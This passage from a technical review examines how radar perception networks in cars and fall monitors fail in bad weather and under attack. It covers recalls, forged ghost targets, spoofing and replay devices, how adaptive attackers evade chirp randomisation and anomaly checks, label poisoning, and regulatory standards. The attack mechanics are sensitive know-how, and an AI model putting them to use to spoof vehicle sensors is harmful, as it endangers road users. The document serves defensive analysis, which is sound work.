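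### Weather and unfamiliar scenes

Bad weather such as rain and snow affects radar, though less than it affects cameras or lidar. Leitgeb and colleagues compared their radar-only network with published results for other systems on the K-Radar dataset. The table gives average precision for cars, which is mAP for a single class.

| System | Normal weather | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
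| Radar only (RADE-Net) | 0.607 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.676 |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.490 | 0.505 |
| Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | 0.845 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.449 |
| Lidar only (Voxel-RCNN) | 0.818 | 0.488 | 0.471 | 0.372 |

The lidar systems were much better in normal weather but lost about half their score in heavy snow. In rain, radar alone did no better than a camera and lidar together. The radar network scored high in fog, but Leitgeb and colleagues attribute such results to differences in the number and distance of labelled objects in the recordings, so the score doesn't mean that fog helps radar.

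The scores also depend on how precisely the network has to locate a car. Across all weather conditions, RADE-Net scored 0.641 when its predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 30%, and 0.390 when the threshold was 50%. The test covered only a strip 72 metres long and less than 13 metres wide.

The network did far worse on other road users. When the researchers trained it on several kinds of object, it scored 0.054 for pedestrians and 0.015 for bicycles. Its score for buses and trucks was 0.373 in normal weather and 0.011 in rain. Pedestrians and cyclists appear rarely in K-Radar, and they return weak echoes that artefacts around larger objects can cover. A system that relied on this network alone would miss most pedestrians even without an attacker.

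K-Radar's weather labels are a rough guide to difficulty. *RAF* (2026) sorted the dataset's 58 recordings by what the camera could still show, and found the image completely obscured in 9, partly obscured in 28 and clear in 21. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations use the same weather categories for training and testing, so they don't measure how a network performs in weather that was absent from training. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) does keep fog out of the training data, but such tests can be small, since one of its fog recordings has 558 labelled objects in 597 frames.

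Changing the radar can make a network's input as unfamiliar as a change in the weather can. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, warns that antenna layout, CFAR settings and manufacturers' processing all change the points a network receives. A network trained on one sensor may learn the effects of that sensor's processing instead of general features of radar data. A supplier's software update could then produce unfamiliar input even on an ordinary road in clear weather.

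### What recalls and investigations show

The clearest official case against a radar is a truck recall. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes software that fails to save the radar's settings and reverts to a default value for its mounting position, which is too far to the left. The radar may then treat slow or stationary objects in the left lane as if they were in the truck's path. This resembles the turned sensor in Rad-R, although here the sensor was in the right place. Paccar estimates that 0.1% of the recalled trucks, about six vehicles, have the defect.

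Hyundai issued a much larger recall, which involves cameras. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, says software in the front cameras may cause emergency braking to start too early. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) quotes Hyundai's description of the software as "conservatively tuned" to speed, driver input and the distance to other vehicles. OECD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Vehicles Due to AI Braking System Malfunction* (2026) classes the case as an AI incident, but that entry is machine-generated and is not evidence that a learned model caused the fault.

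General Motors recalled trucks for unexpected braking in 2024, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026) shows that dealers had repaired 93% of them by April 2026. The cause is less certain. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* cites Kelley Blue Book, a car-pricing company, as saying that miscalibrated software affected the front cameras.

NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 32 reports of automatic braking errors without assigning a cause. Land Line describes another investigation, of Freightliner and Western Star trucks, that began in 2023, but gives no finding from it.

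| Case | Vehicles | Reported harm | Sensor held responsible | Learned model at fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paccar recall 26V744 | More than 6,000 | No injuries | Radar, through its software | Unknown |
| Hyundai recall 26V316 | 421,078 | 4 crashes, 4 alleged injuries | Front camera, through its software | Unknown |
| General Motors recall 24V133 | 55,755 | Not given | Front camera, according to a second-hand account | Unknown |
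| Investigation EA25006, opened October 2025 | Not given | 32 reports of errors | Unknown | Unknown |
| Freightliner and Western Star, opened 2023 | Not given | 24 reports of crashes, 13 of injury, 1 of a death | Unknown | Unknown |

Drivers' accounts can't always fill these gaps. Truck drivers told NHTSA about false braking at shadows, which radar cannot detect. But a bridge that casts a shadow also reflects radar, so a driver may attribute the braking to the shadow when the system was responding to the bridge.

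The recalls and the Freightliner investigation all concern unwanted braking. Failures to brake may be harder to discover, because the resulting crash can look like the driver's mistake, whereas a driver notices a sudden stop on an empty road. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often radar misses an obstacle.

### A natural ghost and a forged one

Suppose the radar on an oncoming car 40 metres away uses the same chirp as the victim's radar and happens to start it 0.1 microseconds later. The signal takes another 0.13 microseconds to arrive. The victim's radar treats the total of 0.23 microseconds as the time for a round trip, so it measures an object 35 metres away in the direction of the oncoming car. An attacker in the same place who chose the same delay would produce the same beat frequency and direction.

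If a natural ghost and a forged one are equally strong, a network that receives only one frame gets the same numbers from both. The pre-crash detector built by Zaumseil and colleagues uses a single measurement cycle, so it could not distinguish them. Over several frames, the natural ghost is usually identifiable because the two radars' clocks drift relative to each other, which makes the ghost appear to move quickly towards or away from the victim. A skilled attacker corrects for this drift, so a check designed for ordinary interference could remove the natural ghost and accept the forged one.

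The natural ghost also has to appear in a dangerous place by chance. It appears between 10 and 50 metres away only if the other chirp starts within a particular 0.27-microsecond window. An attacker can aim for that window every time, but a random start falls in it about 4% of the time at the chirp rate that Bazzi and colleagues used for front radars.

### Frequency against choice

Suppose a million cars each drive 435 hours a year (the weekly figure used by Bazzi and colleagues, scaled to a year) and each brakes falsely once every 10,000 hours. Together they would make 43,500 false stops a year. If another vehicle is dangerously close behind in 1% of them, 435 would be dangerous. An attacker who always waits for a close follower would need only 435 successful attacks to cause the same number of dangerous stops.

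So a deliberate failure can count for as much as a hundred accidental ones, but accidental failures are still the larger hazard if they are more than a hundred times as common. They probably are today, because the over-the-air attacks described earlier required special equipment and a suitable position. That could change if the equipment became cheap, since one device beside a busy junction could disturb many cars in a day.

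A software error can produce the same fault in thousands of vehicles whenever the same situation occurs, even without an attacker, as the Hyundai recall suggests. An ordinary failure can also help an attacker. If a certain arrangement of metal beside a road regularly hides a car, someone can reproduce it deliberately. Zhu and colleagues used panels in their experiments to exploit the same dependence on reflections.

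The lack of attackers in official records is weaker evidence than it seems, because a car that stores only its final list of detections may record a forged ghost and a natural one the same way. Investigators would need the raw samples, or recordings from another sensor, to tell whether someone deliberately caused the braking.

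## How well do the defences hold?

Radar defences often work against the attack they were designed for but do much worse once the attacker adapts. Randomly varying a radar's signal can break up the ghost target created by a transmitter that sends its own chirps, but a device that returns the radar's own chirp copies most of those variations. A scheme from 2025 can detect that kind of device too. Checks on the finished measurement have a limit that better software cannot remove, so the most dependable protection comes from evidence the attacker does not control.

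### Randomising the signal

A spoofing transmitter that makes its own chirps has to predict what the radar will send next, and random changes to the radar's chirps make that prediction wrong. In 2020, Sun and colleagues tried this defence against their own spoofing attack by randomly changing either the starting phase or the starting frequency of each chirp.

The receiver compares each echo with the chirp the radar has just sent. Both contain the random starting phase, so it cancels out. The spoofer's chirps lack it, so their phase jumps from one chirp to the next, and the Fourier transform that measures speed spreads the ghost over all speeds. Over N chirps, matching phases produce a peak with N² times the power of a single chirp, while random phases produce about N times. The radar used 128 chirps per frame, so the power of the ghost's peak should shrink to about 1/128. In the test, the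 ghost became a smear without a distinct peak. Its energy remained, so a strong enough signal could still jam the radar at that distance.

Randomising the radar's starting frequency changes the distance at which a spoofed ghost appears. If a chirp rises by 20 MHz every microsecond and the radar moves its starting frequency by 20 MHz, a spoofer still using the old frequency is in effect a microsecond early or late, which moves the ghost by 150 metres.

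The spoofer in the phase test sent every chirp with a starting phase of zero and did not follow the phase changes. The result confirms the mechanism but is little evidence of how well the defence would hold against an attacker who adapts.

Changing frequency usually lowers a radar's resolution, because the radar needs a wide sweep to separate nearby objects. In *BlueFMCW*, Moon, Park and Kim (2020) proposed hopping randomly between narrower pieces of the band, then aligning their phases to combine them into one wide sweep. In their simulations, this reduced interference and spoofing without loss of resolution.

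Secret but fixed settings offer much less protection. *WASTON* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues) describes a low-cost system that uses an ordinary commercial radar to work out another radar's mode and settings, which previously took expensive laboratory equipment. A radar therefore has to change its settings faster than an attacker can measure them.

### Looking for echoes that should not exist

Computers often authenticate each other by challenge and response. One sends a random number, and the other returns an answer that only a legitimate partner could calculate. A parked car can't calculate an answer for a radar, so the challenge has to be physical. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) presents PyCRA, a method that varies the sensor's transmission at secret times, for example by switching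 it off. A real object then has nothing to reflect, so any signal that still arrives must have another source. Sun and colleagues describe PyCRA as a defence for magnetic sensors and radio-tag readers, so its results do not transfer directly to car radar.

PyCRA's only secret is the timing of the changes, and an attack called *Sampling Race* exploits this. The sensor's electronics need time to respond, and they sample the signal only at intervals. The defence fails against an attacker who adapts to it by using faster electronics to detect the silence and stop transmitting before the sensor can detect the attack.

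The attacker gets extra time if the sensor is a radar, because real echoes keep arriving after the transmitter stops. Echoes from an object 150 metres away continue for a microsecond. The end of the transmission takes 0.12 microseconds to reach an attacker 35 metres away, and the attacker's last signal takes equally long to travel back. That leaves about three-quarters of a microsecond to react. Sun and colleagues' equipment needed one to three microseconds to recognise a chirp, so it would have been too slow, but not by much.

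The silence test can also raise false alarms in dense traffic, because a silent radar still receives chirps from neighbouring cars and the test alone can't distinguish them from an attack. With 20 interfering radars, as in the simulated motorway of Bazzi and colleagues, the alarm might go off too often to be useful.

Ordean and Garcia describe a related method, spatio-temporal challenge-response, which sends each signal through one of several narrow beams chosen at random. The radar rejects any reflection it cannot match to the beam it used. It can therefore detect a transmitter that responds at the wrong moment, but a device that only returns what it receives sends nothing unless some of the beam's energy reaches it.

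### Devices that return the live signal

Vennam and colleagues built a device that returns the radar's own chirp with a shifted frequency, so the copy preserves any pause or random starting phase. They argue that their attack would also work against BlueFMCW, because the copy preserves the random hops too.

The argument is convincing for pauses and random phases but weaker for frequency hops. An object that delays the signal by τ changes its phase by 2πfτ, where f is the transmitted frequency. A device that shifts the frequency by F adds a phase of 2πFt at time t. In an ordinary chirp, frequency rises steadily with time, so the two effects look the same and the radar reads the shift as a distance. When the radar sends the pieces of its sweep in random order, frequency no longer follows time. A real object's echoes still fit together after the radar sorts them by frequency, but the device's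 signals may not. At a shift of 100 kHz, the added phase completes a full turn every 10 microseconds, so a piece sent a few microseconds out of order arrives with a clearly wrong phase. BlueFMCW would break up the ghost only if its phase alignment did not also correct this mismatch. Testing the two systems against each other would show whether it does.

Hybrid chirps exploit a similar difference by alternating between two slopes. The device's frequency shift F changes the measured distance by cF/(2S), where S is the slope and c is the speed of light. If a device 35 metres away creates a ghost at 15 metres when the chirp rises by 20 MHz per microsecond, the same shift puts the ghost at 19 metres when the chirp rises by 25 MHz per microsecond, while a real car would appear at the same distance on both slopes.

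*Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing* (Qian and Pathak, 2025) points out two weaknesses of this approach. An attacker can measure the slope of each chirp, either in the previous frame or as it arrives. The radar also performs worse, because it can't properly combine chirps with different slopes. Chirps of the same slope come only half as often, which halves the range of speeds that the radar can measure. With 60 microseconds between chirps at 77 GHz, the limit falls from about 16 to 8 metres per second in either direction. A car approaching at 10 metres per second would then seem to be moving away at 6.

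### Separating a shift from a delay

Qian and Pathak's own scheme, SCR, changes the timing between chirps but not the settings of each chirp. A frequency shift large enough to forge a distance shifts the phase by many full cycles between chirps, and when the chirps are evenly spaced, the leftover fraction of a cycle looks like a speed.

If the radar waits one microsecond longer before a chirp, the phase changes by about 2 degrees for a real object approaching at 10 metres per second, and by 108 degrees for a device with a shift of 300 kHz. SCR sends the odd-numbered chirps at regular intervals and the even-numbered ones at irregular intervals, and calculates a separate speed spectrum for each group. A real object produces a peak in both spectra, but the ghost produces one only in the spectrum from the regularly spaced chirps.

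A device that forges only a speed uses a much smaller shift, so this test may miss it. SCR therefore also splits each chirp into a lower and an upper frequency band. Real motion shifts the frequency in proportion to the transmitted frequency, while the device adds the same shift to both bands. An object moving at 10 metres per second causes a shift of 5,200 Hz at 78 GHz and 5,333 Hz at 80 GHz, a difference of 133 Hz. At a false speed of 1 metre per second, the expected difference is only 13 Hz, and a 30-millisecond frame can normally separate frequencies no closer than about 33 Hz, so slow ghosts should be harder to detect.

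Qian and Pathak tested SCR indoors and outdoors with a 77 GHz radar and a prototype device, and report that it detected almost all the shifted signals. The table compares how each change affects two kinds of attacker. Most entries follow from how the change works, and experiments cover only some of them.

| Change to the radar's signal | Transmitter that sends its own chirps | Device that shifts and returns the live chirp |
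| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pauses | Exposed if it keeps sending | Falls silent with the radar |
| Random starting phase | Ghost smears across all speeds | Ghost survives |
| Random starting frequency | Ghost moves or disappears | Ghost may break up |
| Alternating slopes | Has to match each slope | Ghost jumps between distances, unless the device measures each slope in time |
| Irregular timing and split chirps (SCR) | Has to predict every start | Detected in tests |

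SCR is designed for attackers who add a frequency shift. An attacker who knew about SCR could delay the chirp instead, as a real object does. But a delay can only make the ghost appear farther away than the device, so SCR would still prevent the most dangerous ghost, the one between the attacker's car and the victim. Changing the shift for every chirp might also get past the test, but it would bring back the timing problem that Vennam's device was built to avoid. Changing the waveform cannot reveal a passive reflector like those in TileMask, because such a reflector adds neither a shift nor an unnatural delay.

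### Checks on the measurement

Forged signals often contain physical errors that a radar can check for, but the two checks described here stopped being reliable once someone designed an attack to pass them. Some early reflecting devices produced a row of evenly spaced ghosts as a by-product of how they altered the signal, and Vennam and colleagues note that a radar could easily recognise this pattern. Their own device does not produce it. It can also match the ghost's strength to its false distance, so it would pass a check for implausibly strong or weak echoes.

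Sun and colleagues looked for less obvious traces of spoofing by calculating how widely the strength and phase of each received signal were spread, how lopsided the distributions were and how many extreme values they contained. A learning algorithm then drew a boundary around 3,000 ordinary signals and classed anything outside it as an attack. It detected 98.9% of 3,000 spoofed signals.

The test set contained only spoofed signals, so this figure does not measure false alarms. The radar sent about 30,000 chirps a second. If the algorithm judged each chirp separately and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 300 false alarms a second. The spoofer also did not try to imitate the statistics of ordinary signals. A similar check used against Chen and colleagues' passive tags did little better than guessing.

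*mmGuard* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a countermeasure to physical adversarial attacks on millimetre-wave radar. Kortz and colleagues list it among defences based on anomaly detection, which flag abnormal measurements, and object that such defences assume an attack will produce an anomaly. Their objection concerns attackers who deliberately avoid anomalies, so a high detection rate against known attacks would not resolve it.

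#### A limit on all such checks

The objection can be made precise for measurement-level deception. If a forgery differs from a real event's measurement by no more than the sensor's own noise, a check that uses only the measurement cannot reject the forgery without also rejecting repeated measurements of the real event.

Kortz and colleagues set their tolerance so that 99% of repeated measurements of an unchanged scene fall within it. A check this strict would wrongly reject 1% of genuine measurements, or one every five seconds for a radar that measures 20 times a second. A practical check would have to be looser, because two real falls differ from each other far more than two measurements of the same fall. The forger therefore has more leeway than the formal limit suggests.

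The argument leaves open whether a forger can get this close. A sensor with more antennas, a wider band and less noise can make a full forgery infeasible, even though no software check could detect one that succeeded.

Evidence from outside the measurement is not subject to this limit. For a fall monitor, this evidence could come from a door sensor that shows nobody has entered the room, or from a second radar on another wall, since the forger would then have to match two views of the same fall. Kortz and colleagues suggest checking for consistency across several links and hopping to frequencies at which the attacker's panel does not work. Frequency hopping would help even against a panel that returns the live signal, because a panel built for one band cannot control reflections in another. They also suggest keeping the sensor's beam settings secret, so that an attacker cannot practise on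 a replica.

Secrecy cannot be the only defence, because secret settings would not stop another of their attacks, in which a switchable panel replaces an object and copies its reflections. The attacker must measure the object beforehand but needs no knowledge of the sensor. The researchers copied an irregular metal object and two cardboard sheets with metal lettering. Measured by the energy of the error, each copy was at least 2.4 times closer to its original than the two most similar originals were to each other. The copies also stayed closer to their originals when the panel moved along a track about 44 centimetres long. The tests used simple objects and Wi-Fi frequencies, so they are weak evidence that someone could copy a car.

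### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training tries to make the network itself less sensitive. For each training example, a search finds the disturbance that increases the error most, and the network then learns from the disturbed example:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, and the other symbols are defined as before. The search makes training slower. The network often also has to be larger to recognise both ordinary and disturbed inputs, so it needs more computation every time it runs.

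Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tried to reduce that running cost for synthetic-aperture radar, which combines echoes from a moving aircraft or satellite into a detailed image. They first trained networks on adversarial inputs in which no pixel changed by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness scale. They then removed parts of each network one at a time, ranking them by

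priority = predicted hardware saving / importance for robustness

The method first removes parts that take up a lot of the chip but contribute little to robustness. The designer decides in advance how much robustness the network may lose, and the method produces a range of smaller networks within that limit. It also stores most of the remaining weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

On two collections of radar images, the networks became up to 18.3 times smaller and needed up to 3.1 times fewer calculations. On a reconfigurable chip, they ran up to 68 times faster than on an ordinary processor and 6.4 times faster than on a graphics processor, and were up to 170 and 33 times more energy-efficient, respectively. These are best cases, and the speed and energy figures compare different kinds of chip, so they do not isolate the benefit of a smaller network. Still, the results suggest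 that computing and energy demands alone are not a good reason to leave adversarial training out of an edge device.

The attacker in this work adapts only to a limited extent. Wickramasinghe and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under an attack computed with full knowledge of the network, which is a fair test of the defence. But the test uses the same kind of attack as the training, one that limits the change to each pixel. An attacker with metal reflectors can exceed that limit by changing a few areas by a large amount. Zhu and colleagues designed retraining around their own reflectors, and it still failed in about a third of simulated cases.

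### Proofs and unfamiliar input

A test can only show that a particular search found no successful attack. Certified robustness means a mathematical proof that no disturbance below a certain size can change the output, so it doesn't matter how cleverly the attacker adapts within that limit. One general method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p of at least one half under noise of strength σ, no disturbance smaller than

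σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With p at 99%, the protected size is 2.3σ.

This guarantee is hard to provide for radar. Protection against larger disturbances requires more noise, which can hide the faint echo of a cyclist. Processing a thousand noisy copies in a 50-millisecond measurement cycle would leave 50 microseconds for each, unless the processor could handle many at once. The guarantee also holds only up to a certain change in the network's input, while an attacker on the road is limited by transmitted power, so engineers would have to convert one limit into the other.

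Neither adversarial training nor a certificate can help against measurement-level deception, because the change from an empty room to a forged fall is large, and the network is supposed to respond to large changes.

Some systems add a detector for unfamiliar input, which warns when a measurement differs too much from the training data. Sun and colleagues, for example, apply a statistical check before the network. Such a detector could also warn of ordinary failures caused by a new kind of weather or a change in the sensor's processing. But it can't distinguish an attack from an unusual but harmless scene, and an attacker who knows the detector can search for an input that deceives the network without triggering a warning. This search becomes easier when a car has to work on more varied roads, because the detector then has to accept a wider range of input.

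### Removing false labels

Defences against data poisoning act before the product exists. Singha and colleagues counter false labels with a vote among similar recordings, which does not need a set of examples known to be correct. The network first learns, without using the labels, which radar recordings resemble each other, so false labels can't distort this stage. A recording then counts as trustworthy if its original label agrees well enough with those of its nearest neighbours. The network trains further on pairs of trustworthy recordings, and a new classifier then learns to name the movements.

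This should work well against scattered false labels. If 30% of the labels near a recording are wrong at random, about 75 of its 250 neighbours have false labels, far fewer than the 125 needed for half the vote. An attacker who knows the method would concentrate the false labels on recordings that resemble each other. Each of the 25 volunteers in this dataset contributed on average about 71 recordings of each movement, so one dishonest volunteer could not supply most of a recording's neighbours, but two who move very similarly might.

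Singha and colleagues describe the three attacks they studied as basic forms and say that an attacker could devise many variations. The backdoor attack by Bi and colleagues may be a harder case. If recordings of people wearing the reflector mainly resemble each other, each recording's nearest neighbours will have the same false label, and the vote will confirm it.

### Other sensors and a safe fallback

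Comparing data from different sensors can expose a forgery that is undetectable from one sensor's data alone. For example, a second radar in another band would not detect the ghost from Vennam's device, although an attacker could carry a second device.

Two radars in the same band but at different places on the car offer a weaker check. Suppose they are 1.5 metres apart and an attacker 35 metres ahead makes both measure a ghost at 10 metres. Each radar places the ghost on its own line of sight to the attacker's device, so the two positions are about 1.1 metres apart. But a real car ahead could produce the same gap, because it is wider than that and the two radars can receive their strongest echoes from different parts of it. The check would therefore need several measurements, or a radar that can resolve a car's shape.

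Cameras provide more independent evidence, but Zhu and colleagues used full knowledge of a fusion system to design panels that deceived its camera, lidar and radar together. This was a fair test of an adaptive attack at a location the attacker had prepared.

Detecting an attack is only useful if the system can respond safely. Ignoring the radar leaves the car with its cameras, which are least reliable in the dark, when radar is most useful. Braking hard at every alarm would give the attacker the sudden stop they wanted. Anyone who can trigger the detector can trigger the fallback, so the fallback has to be mild enough to be safe even when it is unnecessary. Slowing down gradually and leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead meets this condition better than an emergency stop.

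The car could also rely briefly on predictions from its last trusted measurements, but these predictions soon become inaccurate. If the car in front starts braking at 8 metres per second squared just after the last good measurement, a prediction that assumes constant speed is wrong by 1 metre after half a second and by 16 metres after two seconds. Prediction can cover a brief attack, but not one as long as the 20 seconds of false readings that Vennam and colleagues recorded.

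A fall monitor has a simpler fallback, because a person can go and look. If its checks fail, it can report that its measurements are no longer reliable, which is safer than continuing to report that all is well. Frequent reports of this kind would make carers less attentive, just as false fall alarms do, so this fallback depends on checks that rarely fail when nothing is wrong.

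## Can a radar network be shown to be safe enough?

A manufacturer can show that a learned radar function rarely fails in a stated range of ordinary conditions, although ruling out very rare failures takes an enormous amount of testing. The manufacturer can't show the same for attacks, because an attacker chooses the conditions. Testing can show only that the function withstood particular attackers with known equipment, knowledge and time.

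Manufacturers usually present evidence of safety in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several standards and laws influence what goes into it, but a forged echo can be outside the scope of all of them.

### One missed car, several standards

Suppose a car's radar network misses a vehicle parked in its lane. The standard that applies depends on the cause.

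The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems, such as a damaged memory chip that changes the network's parameters. Engineers grade each hazard by how serious the injury would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could prevent the harm. For the highest grade, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A network that runs exactly as designed and still misses a car has not malfunctioned as the standard defines it, so meeting the target is not evidence that such misses are rare.

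If the electronics work but the network fails on a parked vehicle because of its unusual shape, the failure is covered by ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality. The manufacturer looks for conditions that trigger such failures, tests them, and argues that the remaining risk from unknown conditions is low enough. The standard sets no failure rate that every function must meet, and it does not cover cybersecurity threats.

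ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, testing, and monitoring after release, and it calls for an argument that the AI system is safe. The manufacturer still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

If someone had fixed reflectors to the parked vehicle, the case would come under the vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The manufacturer lists the harm an attacker could cause, traces possible attack routes, rates how feasible each one is and decides how to respond. An analysis that covers only data links, ports and software updates would miss attacks that use false echoes. A manufacturer can also rate a radar attack as too difficult to matter and accept the risk without testing it.

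These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the European Union and other places that apply it. Before a vehicle type can be approved, its manufacturer has to assess the cybersecurity risks and test whether the protective measures work. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The regulation does not prescribe a radar test, so the manufacturer and the approval authority have to decide how much testing is enough.

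This division of work can leave a risk that neither team analyses. The safety team may regard reflectors as a security problem, while the security team regards a missed vehicle as a perception error. Including the same missed vehicle in both analyses would make such an omission less likely.

### What the braking rules test

The US rule for emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, requires all new light vehicles to have collision warnings and to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians, according to Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a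 vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

These are demanding requirements for a sensor. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop from 62 mph (100 km/h), not counting any delay. In the TileMask experiment, the detector first found the vehicle ahead at 8 metres, which at that speed would be too late to stop if the vehicle were standing still.

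The rule might not take effect on schedule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports the extension as settled, but Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, notes that the existing deadlines stand until the agency issues a final rule. In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Carmakers are also challenging the rule in court. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes their claim that the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000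 injuries a year.

Jacob notes that the standard also includes tests to limit false activations and requires the car to detect certain malfunctions and alert the driver. A forged echo might not trigger a malfunction alert, because the radar that receives the echo is working normally.

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans. Testers drive each scenario twice and may repeat it once if a run fails. A system that fails independently in 10% of runs would still complete two successful runs about 97% of the time. The regulation also limits the total share of failed runs, which makes passing by luck less likely. However, such a test is meant to confirm basic performance and can't measure a low failure rate.

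### How the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act places strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, including requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15. Where appropriate, developers must address attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. AI can be classed as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess the product.

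The Act's requirements apply differently depending on which section of its Annex I lists the law that governs a product. Products under Section A laws must meet the requirements directly. For products under Section B laws, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, applies only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and a group of closing articles.

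| Radar product | Section of Annex I | When the high-risk requirements apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | B | Only through future vehicle rules |
| Machine with a radar safety zone | B, moved from A in 2026 | Through machinery rules that have to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical device | A | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 therefore does not bind a carmaker directly. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also amends two EU regulations on vehicle approval and safety. These amendments require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules on AI safety components in vehicles.

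The new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in Section B products to check whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. A carmaker could therefore test a radar network on the road against requirements that do not yet apply to it, under a plan agreed with an authority. Permission to test would not by itself allow anyone to transmit false echoes in traffic.

From January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require control systems, where the circumstances and risks call for it, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The European Commission now has to add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act.

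The security laws that apply to a home monitor can depend on its intended purpose. A bedside radar sold to diagnose a breathing disorder is a medical device, while a similar radar sold for general wellbeing may not be. EU medical device law requires software makers to consider information security, and since 2023 US law has required makers of many connected medical devices to provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

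The 2026 amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience, and the developer determines the intended purpose. But the definition still includes a component whose failure endangers health, so a manufacturer may still have to meet the requirements even if it describes a fall monitor as a convenience product.

Some products will be exempt for longer than the dates suggest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the date the Act sets for it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment applies this exception to every unit of the same type and model, including those sold later. A medical radar first sold in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale without meeting the new requirements. An important dispute could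 arise over whether retraining its network counts as a significant design change.

None of the provisions described here sets a standard test in which a radar receives forged echoes. UN Regulation 155 and Article 15 come closest, since both require effective protection against attacks. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that it has to run such a test to meet them, but another could conclude otherwise from its own risk analysis. The AI Act now treats a product as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on connected products. That could leave forged echoes untested if the manufacturer's evidence is mainly about hacking.

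### What 300 successful trials show

Suppose a car completes 300 independent braking trials without a failure. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials falls below 5% once the failure rate p exceeds about 1%. Engineers who see none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of 3/n at this confidence level. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

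A system that brakes only when the driver has failed to react might be acceptable with a failure rate of 1%, because it would still prevent many collisions. False braking should be measured per hour of driving, because it can happen at any time on the road. To show that it happens less than once in 10,000 hours, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 hours of driving without a false stop. A hundred cars, each driven for 8 hours and 22 minutes a week, would take about 36 weeks to cover that.

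For a rate of one in 100 million hours, the same calculation gives 300 million hours, or almost 700 years for a thousand cars driven the same number of hours each week. Direct testing cannot establish such a rate before sale, so the manufacturer has to combine tests with other evidence, such as an analysis of how independent the sensors are.

#### When 300 trials count for fewer

The calculation assumes independent trials. Suppose the engineers run the 300 trials over ten days, 30 a day, and the weather, target vehicle and sensor alignment stay the same throughout each day. If outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4%. The engineers can't measure this correlation from a test with no failures, so they have to assume a value or vary the conditions more.

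For the same reason, Mallick and colleagues treat their fault-diagnosis networks' near-perfect score on familiar recordings as an upper limit, not a test of how well the networks generalise. Counting thousands of frames from one journey as separate trials would ignore this problem.

#### Why an attacker escapes the calculation

Suppose that one approach in every thousand includes an arrangement of roadside metal that always hides the vehicle ahead. The average failure rate is 0.1%. There is a 74% chance that 300 random trials would never include that arrangement, and testers would correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%.

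An attacker who finds the arrangement can build it beside a road. The car then fails every time, although the safety calculation is still correct for ordinary driving. In symbols, safety tests estimate

average of F(e) over ordinary conditions e

where F(e) is the probability of failure in condition e. Security depends on

maximum over attacks a of [ average of F(e, a) over the conditions e in which the attacker uses a ]

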